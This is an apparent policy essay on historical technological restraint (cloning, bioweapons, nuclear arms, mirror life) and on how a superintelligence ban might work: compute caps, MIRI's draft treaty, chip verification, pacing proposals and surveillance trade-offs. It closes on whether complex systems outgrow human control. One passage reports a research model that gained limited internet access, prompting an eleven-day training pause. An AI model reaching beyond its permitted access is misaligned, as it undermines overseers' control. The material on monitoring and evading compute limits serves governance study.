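In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and most countries soon banned human reproductive cloning. Sandberg thinks the bans have worked simply because very few people want to clone anyone. They are therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a technology they badly wanted.

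More people might want to edit an embryo's genes, to spare a child a disease or give it an advantage. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Sandberg cites the case as an example of someone acting without state oversight. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and few if any others copied him.

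The norm failed to prevent the first case but still discouraged others. It could survive a breach because He Jiankui's experiment directly affected only a few children. A rule against something that could kill millions of people the first time anyone did it would have to work every time.

### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Three years later, governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's part in it until 1992.

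The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate. Chemical weapons are easier to police, and Sandberg says the organisation that enforces the ban on them is fairly effective, although some states have acquired and used them anyway. Sandberg nonetheless thinks that taboo and broad political agreement have limited the spread of biological weapons so far.

The Soviet case is discouraging because the temptation to build biological weapons was not very strong. Germs are slow and unpredictable, they can infect the side that releases them, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Its leaders developed biological weapons despite the ban, perhaps because they expected to get away with it. They don't seem to have used them in war, so the ban may still have helped to prevent their use.

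### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today only nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Yusuf (2016) reviewed declassified American intelligence estimates and the work of outside experts, and found that their projections were also, overall, far too pessimistic.

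States have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, by Maas's count, and abandoned most of them. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, said that Sweden and Switzerland stopped early because of the cost, and that Argentina and Brazil gave up once the Cold War ended, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. Other states coerced Iraq, Libya and Syria into ending their programmes, according to Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?*.

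The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 now has 191 members, but it was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. The treaty had no effective verification, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes declined to join. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than law to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Physical constraints also limited it, since a bomb needs rare materials that are expensive to refine and require plants with few other uses.

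In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent the bomb, contrary to a common view. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. If weapons designers retired without training successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

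MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support for the project, but copying the design took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi added that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced bomb designers left.

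Missing skills explain only part of the Soviet delay, since producing plutonium in a country ruined by war also took an enormous effort. Both countries did succeed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that somebody willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Forgetting would therefore probably slow rearmament, giving other countries time to notice and respond, but it would not make it impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament would also mean dismantling the institutions and materials that sustain the weapons, and changing what the weapons mean to people.

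### Mirror life and the Collingridge dilemma

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life almost always uses only one form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, RAND, 2026) says that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

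In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts their warning that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and invade ecosystems. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been taking the first steps towards a mirror cell in her laboratory. Her conversations with biosecurity experts raised the alarm, according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

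Many organisations have responded to concerns about mirror life, but so far just with statements, guidance and discussion. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would pose no severe risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment has convened an international group to work out where governments should set limits. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady describes a moratorium as a sensible first step that governments have yet to agree on.

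Scientists also disagree about which work on mirror biology to rule out. Mirror molecules pose little danger and could make better drugs because they last longer in the body. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins, falls between a useful molecule and a dangerous organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists regard it as a red line, while others want it for manufacturing. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could make it cheaper and accessible to more people.

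This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and jobs depend on it and change is expensive. Sandberg adds that people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

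The scientists who gave the warning are trying to escape the dilemma by acting on a prediction, which may be wrong. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. Researchers can test some of this without making an organism, for example by studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules. They can learn more about the danger while control is still fairly easy, which is not possible with every technology.

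Mirror life is an encouraging case, because scientists questioned work that some of them had wanted to do. But it has been an issue for only two years, nobody expects to profit much from a mirror bacterium, and nobody knows how to make one. BBC Science Focus reported that no group was known to be trying to make one.

### Whether restraint needs a substitute

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power was held back because it had substitutes, and cloning because its benefits were slow to arrive. They think the true test of restraint is a technology that does something nothing else can do, and their main example is nuclear weapons.

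Substitutes explain many of the successes. Ordinary trials produced Covid-19 vaccines only a few months later than challenge trials might have. Soldiers who are forbidden to use blinding weapons still have guns. Even nuclear power fits fairly well. Coal and gas are nearly as cheap, if one ignores the deaths and climate damage they cause, because the $16 billion a year that Americans might save with nuclear power is only about 4% of what they spend on electricity.

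Geoengineering is a weaker example. No large country has tried it, even though it would work within months or years and cost far less than cutting emissions fast enough to have the same effect. But a net gain of $10 billion a year is not an overwhelming advantage for a large country, so this doesn't refute the claim that people always develop technologies that offer such an advantage.

The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of the determinists' case. As they would expect, one country built the bomb and others followed. But governments abandoned more than twenty programmes that they had started or considered, so the advantage of having the bomb did not lead every capable state to build it. Protection by a nuclear-armed ally may explain why some American allies did without the bomb, but it does not explain why Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral, did too.

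None of these cases shows the whole world refusing a technology that offered a quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage. But very few such technologies have existed. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, and the United States developed them during a world war, when it feared that Germany would get them first. One case in such unusual conditions can't prove that restraint must always fail.

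### What lists of cases leave out

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though many need further study. We can't calculate from these how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many technologies people could have held back. 160 cases would be 80% of 200 technologies but less than 1% of 20,000. The cases collected by AI Impacts have the same limitation, because its researchers looked specifically for tempting technologies that people had resisted.

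Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than proposals that nobody built. If a government gave up a technology because of its risks, later observers may assume it would never have worked.

People can just as easily mistake a technical failure for restraint. Maas says that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Some delays involved no decision to hold back. For centuries, people in England didn't build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other famous cases may be largely legend. Sandberg finds little evidence that the Ottoman Empire ever banned printing comprehensively, although people often say it did so for three centuries.

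Secrecy biases the lists in the other direction, because a government that has successfully hidden a weapons programme still counts as an example of restraint. For years the Soviet Union appeared to comply with the ban on biological weapons it had helped write, while secretly violating it.

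## Whether superintelligence could be held back

Superintelligence is far more tempting than most technologies people have given up. But it meets one of Sandberg's conditions for an effective ban, because training the best AI systems takes large, expensive and visible infrastructure.

To take advantage of this, governments would have to define what they were forbidding, find where people could do it, check that nobody was, and stop anyone who tried. They would also have to keep this up as the technology got cheaper.

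### What a ban would involve

Governments can't wait until someone has built a superintelligence and then punish them, because enforcement might be impossible by then. They also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Most proposals therefore limit the compute used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4.

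Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. These limits are strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the permitted maximum to train R1, the model it released in January 2025.

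Chips are easiest to find where companies make them. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, points out that ASML makes all the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, especially if they were smuggled. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies look for them using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Large sites would be hard to hide, since 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Small sites would be harder to detect by their electricity use, since 16 H100s draw about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

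Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, especially whether they were training new models or only running old ones. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, describes how chips could be built to help. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answered a monitoring station with a signed message within two milliseconds would have to be within 300 kilometres of it. Manufacturers could also restrict which other chips a chip could connect to, or make it stop working unless somebody kept renewing its licence.

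Peter Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that such mechanisms would have to withstand attacks by governments, and that most are still prototypes. (This is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) If states didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the use of them. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for intrusive inspection when they let each other monitor nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mutual distrust.

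If inspectors found a violation, the coalition in MIRI's draft would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, its members could disrupt the project by other means, which Peter Barnett says might include military force in extreme cases. Leaders worried enough to give up their own AI research would probably be willing to take these steps.

Superintelligence is harder to hold back because AI models are software. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how a government could prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. A treaty therefore has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model.

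It may already be late for the halt in MIRI's draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing models on the assumption that these are not dangerous. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before AI could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. A treaty signed today would probably need to restrict how people use some existing models, and would therefore need many more inspections than MIRI's draft.

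### How long a limit on compute would last

A limit on compute gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, efficiency gains let developers reach the same ability with less compute, or greater ability with the same compute. Under a fixed limit, the largest legal models would therefore keep getting more capable, and small clusters could train models that once required large ones.

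Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100s, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 4,000 years to train it. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about 59,000 times lower in ten years (3¹⁰ = 59,049), and the same sixteen chips will be able to train the model in 25 days.

A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is near the bottom of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months, or about a three- to fourfold fall a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the fall at about 3.5-fold. In August, Peter Barnett gave a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*,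 which measures how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones at various levels of ability. The median across those levels was sixteenfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the need is 59,000 times lower | Time until 16 H100s could train the model within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.5-fold | 8.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 16-fold | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
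| 60-fold | 2.7 years | 2.0 years |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that most of the sixtyfold figure comes from a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. Others could therefore easily match these models with less. This is a good reason not to extend the sixtyfold rate over a decade, since the same waste can be removed only once. But inspectors would still have to worry about such rapid catch-up, because if the first dangerous model were a wasteful one, violators might be able to copy its abilities with much less compute within a year or two.

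The requirement might also fall more slowly for small clusters than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as training runs get larger. If most gains are like this, a violator with sixteen chips would benefit less than the table implies. A ban on large training runs would also slow progress in efficiency, because developers would no longer be working at the scale where such methods help most.

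However, violators might train one model across many small clusters connected by the internet, each within the legal limit. AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this. Governments could respond by lowering the limit or looking for suspicious internet traffic, but both would mean watching more people.

### Why some proposals also limit research

In the example above, a limit on compute alone would fail in about seven and a half years if the compute requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to a factor of 1.2 each year, the limit would last about 45 years. This is the main reason MIRI's draft treaty would also prohibit research that makes general AI systems more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify.

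Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they worry about sudden drops in the compute AI requires as well as the steady decline. The transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also find a different way to build AI that needs little compute, and a treaty based only on counting chips would not stop it.

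The treaty's inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This is more realistic than it sounds, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. But inspectors can't interview AI agents in the same way, and knowing where the human researchers are helps less as AI agents become able to do more of the research.

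### What the main proposals would stop

People were drafting treaties well before AI agents could do research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known proposal since then, the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Tens of thousands of people signed it, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans agreed in polls that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement gives a condition for ending the ban but no means of enforcing it, so signatories may disagree about almost everything in MIRI's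 draft.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would be enforceable. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits in the United States, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed the Act, which could stop the leading companies but not their foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they thought the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

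Aguirre's later version of *Close the Gates* is more permissive than MIRI's treaty. It would limit any AI system to 10²⁷ FLOP in total, a thousand times MIRI's maximum, and to 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so an AI system within these limits could still do the work of at least 10,000 such models. The limits are meant to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and Aguirre concedes that they probably wouldn't prevent dangerous human-level systems. For those, the plan relies on making developers of highly capable, autonomous and general systems pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. This would deter a company that feared being sued, but perhaps not one that expected to either win everything or lose everything.

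Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace overall. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait.

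The wait would hardly affect a company that takes half a year to produce each generation of models, but it would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. However clever they were, new models could help to build their successors at most about four times a year with a 90-day wait, or about six times with a 60-day wait. The rule would therefore prevent an explosion that took weeks but not one that took several years. Companies could also try to avoid the rule by improving their models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater".

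For now, Anthropic will wait only 14 days with each generation, which would allow 26 generations a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations led to an uncontrollable superintelligence, these waits would delay it by 84 days. That figure assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but Anthropic could keep using its older models. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. In response to such criticism, Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because careful companies can build it safely.

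Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. That is a reason to have somebody else set the pace, as Amodei's proposed agency would, at least in part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more serious criticism that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence by trying to stay ahead so that they will copy its safety practices.

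### Holding back a release and holding back the work

A company can refuse to release a model, or it can refuse to train the model or use it for research. Refusing only to release it protects the public from some kinds of misuse but does little to delay superintelligence, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. It also leaves rivals unsure how far ahead the company is, which makes it harder for them to trust a mutual pause.

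This distinction matters more now that the companies have started to hold models back. According to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), many employees of both companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is true because the company would then rely on the model for the research that is hardest to supervise.

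Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

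OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The leading companies can evidently stop very expensive work while competing with each other. But OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days and Anthropic's delay will last weeks, so neither is much evidence of whether a company would stop for years and let a rival overtake it.

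Some AI company employees want governments to make longer delays possible. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Trump resisted calls for a slowdown (Kahn, *Push for AI regulation mounts*, 2026). Later that month, his administration and the industry agreed on a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies have promised under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The auditors may discover dangerous work, but these promises don't limit how much compute a company uses or how fast it improves its models.

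Diplomacy has begun but has not produced limits. The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. He gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), and the Chinese account said only that AI should remain under human control. Neither country has agreed to stop anything or let inspectors in. Still, MIRI's plan has a version that governments could adopt in stages, starting with much the same kind of confidence-building.

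### What prevention would cost

Preventing superintelligence would mean giving up whatever good it could do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a ban reply that people could keep many of these benefits. In November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with an exemption for specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing models. Nobody knows how much of medicine needs general intelligence, so it is unclear whether these models would be enough.

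Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the harm of delaying superintelligence against the risk of building it. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people now alive count. In many of his models, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

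About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. As a rough calculation, suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and that a superintelligence built now would have an 80% chance of being safe. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live to see a safe one should wait another year only if the wait reduces the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points (0.75% of 80%). A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk from 20% to about 14%. This should be fairly easy to achieve if researchers use the time well, but waiting alone won't achieve it. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer delay, because it would affect those generations little, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing.

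Another objection is that a ban would reward whoever broke it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Like Vinge's argument from competition, this is mainly an argument against one country stopping alone. But even a treaty that China had signed could collapse quickly. A country that expelled the inspectors and seized a data centre with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under eight months, or in about three weeks with a million chips. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries far more time to respond, perhaps a decade or more. They chose to keep both so that people could continue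 using AI.

### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said at the event where Hendrycks proposed his pause that enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). This is an exaggeration at present, because inspectors would mostly need to watch chip makers and large data centres, and Aguirre thinks they could do so without seeing anyone's data or models. Scher and colleagues add that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They consider this a greater threat to freedom than inspections. Inspections could still do harm, since a government could abuse its power to track researchers and shut down computers.

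Hodak's objection will become stronger as training gets cheaper, for a reason Bostrom set out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made nuclear bombs at home from ordinary materials. Even if almost everyone were peaceful, a few would have used one, and governments could have stopped them only by watching everybody.

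Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at global cooperation. He discussed extreme surveillance as one way to achieve this, but recognised that it could help a tyrant. Nobody knows whether a technology this dangerous can be invented.

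The surveillance needed to hold back superintelligence depends on how many chips it takes to build. If it takes 100,000, governments need to watch a few hundred buildings and each other. If it takes sixteen, they need to watch offices and garages, and if an ordinary computer is enough, they need to watch everyone. Limiting research that would reduce the number of chips needed is therefore partly a way to avoid mass surveillance, even though it requires some surveillance of researchers. A government that refuses both the limits and the surveillance of researchers may later have to choose between much harsher controls and none.

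### Delay and permanent prevention

Governments could probably delay superintelligence for several years if the United States and China both wanted to. Few companies can make the necessary chips, the largest data centres are hard to hide, and rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Even threefold yearly gains in efficiency would leave time for a treaty to work. The biggest obstacle is political, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, since neither government has shown any wish to stop. The delay would be shorter, or require more intrusive checks, if governments waited until AI could do most AI research or until a dangerous model leaked. Peter Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder, and classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in efficiency and the creation of a dangerous model.

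Permanent prevention would be much harder. Governments would have to limit research as well as chips, and keep doing so through wars, changes of leadership and long periods when nothing seemed to go wrong. If the compute needed fell by even a little each year, almost anyone could eventually obtain enough. It might stop falling at some minimum, but nobody knows where. Aguirre roughly estimates that a human brain performs up to 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years. If no training method could use less compute than that, sixteen H100s would need about forty years to produce a human-level system, and a ban might be enforceable for a very long time. But the brain shows only that this much computation can be enough, and researchers may find methods that need far less.

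The restrictions in MIRI's draft would last only until researchers had spent years successfully solving AI safety problems and agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence.

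## Whether complex technology outgrows human understanding and control

A treaty that lasts until researchers agree they can control a superintelligence assumes that such control could one day be possible. Some writers doubt this because they think technology is becoming too complex for people to understand, and that people can't control what they don't understand. Their argument also applies to machines much simpler than a superintelligence.

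### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that nobody understands a system, they may mean that no single person does, no organisation does, or no human ever could. They often add that nobody can control it, which is a different claim.

*Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (Arbesman, 2016) retells a story about a particle accelerator in Strasbourg. In 1977, a visitor asked whether anyone there understood the whole machine, and a scientist told him that nobody did. Arbesman, who studies complex systems, thinks this answer should make people uncomfortable. But the staff together knew enough to run the accelerator, even though none of them understood all of it.

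Sometimes an organisation fails to understand something that one person could. In 1966, American officials were counting the bridges and railways they had bombed in North Vietnam. Winner (1977) reports in *Autonomous Technology* that analysts working for the Pentagon found nobody was systematically checking whether this damage reduced the North's ability and will to fight. Different offices held different parts of the answer, and no one had put them together.

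Other processes are too long for any human to follow. If a computer performs a billion steps a second, a person checking one step a second would need about 32 years to check one second of its work. Yet meteorologists rely on such computations every day, because they can compare the forecast with the weather that follows.

People can also control things without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making certain hormone-like substances. In the meantime doctors used it fairly safely because they knew what a given dose would do. But they missed at least one serious danger. Around 1980 researchers comparing patients linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. Vane's explanation had not revealed the link.

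A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, is the opposite case. Physicists know its equations exactly, but tiny errors in measuring its starting position soon make any forecast useless. If errors grow tenfold every second, a measurement a million times more accurate extends the forecast by only six seconds. But engineers can balance a double pendulum upright by measuring it constantly and correcting each error before it grows. A driver sliding on ice, by contrast, may understand what is happening and still be unable to stop.

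### Criticism that comes too late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought people might eventually understand any machine they could make, but possibly not until long after it had finished its task. He wrote that human criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

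To prevent a disaster, people have to notice the problem, work out what to do and do it before the harm becomes irreversible. Wiener stressed the first step. He compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. Operators may likewise have a working off switch but not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

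He concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. As evidence that machines could surprise their makers, he cited a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning.

Wiener's argument is stronger than most later ones because it doesn't assume that people can never understand the machine. It applies only if the machine is allowed to act at full speed, and people can sometimes slow it down, make it wait for approval, or build a second machine that stops it automatically.

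### Programs that rest on no theory

Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, rejected the popular belief that computers can do only what people program them to do. A programmer has to follow the grammar of the programming language exactly, but can use the language to express an idea that is still vague. As Winner reports, Minsky also argued that a programmer could set up an evolving system without knowing its limits.

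This worried Joseph Weizenbaum, Minsky's colleague at MIT. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he contrasted Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, with many government and military programs. Mathlab was based on explicit theories, so a user who rejected one of its answers had to find either a programming error or a fault in the mathematics. The government and military programs were "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked, so users had no theory with which to challenge the results. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum added that most of the original programmers had usually left by the time such a system came into use.

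His student Rosenberg (1980) refined the idea in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, arguing that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides on Weizenbaum, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

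The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definitions of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is "epistemically opaque" to someone at a given time if they don't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. It is "essentially" opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Most of the world is opaque to most people in the first sense, but they can change that by studying. Humphreys thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque because they have too many steps for any person or group to follow.

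Later philosophers have found this too simple. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. *Opacity thought through* measures it by how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. This seems more useful than counting the steps nobody has checked. A person can understand why a long sum gives its result without checking every step, but might inspect every number in an AI model and still not know why it gave a certain answer. Alvarado (2021) adds in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity does not come from the person's limits at all.

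Opacity is also much older than computers. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that people can't observe many of the processes in their own brains. Employers have always trusted staff whose thoughts they couldn't inspect, but they know much more about how people tend to behave than about how a new kind of machine does.

### Systems that grow in layers

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, was more interested in whole societies. He argued that people were becoming relatively more ignorant, because total knowledge was growing much faster than what any one person knew. Electronics made this worse by moving work that clerks had once done in the open into sealed equipment.

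He considered the reply that nobody needs to understand plumbing to turn on a tap. He granted that people could do more with such technology, but thought they had become passive users with no say in its design. He also doubted that systems theory or AI would put the scattered knowledge back together. That doubt was reasonable in 1977 but is less convincing now that AI systems can read and explain large programs.

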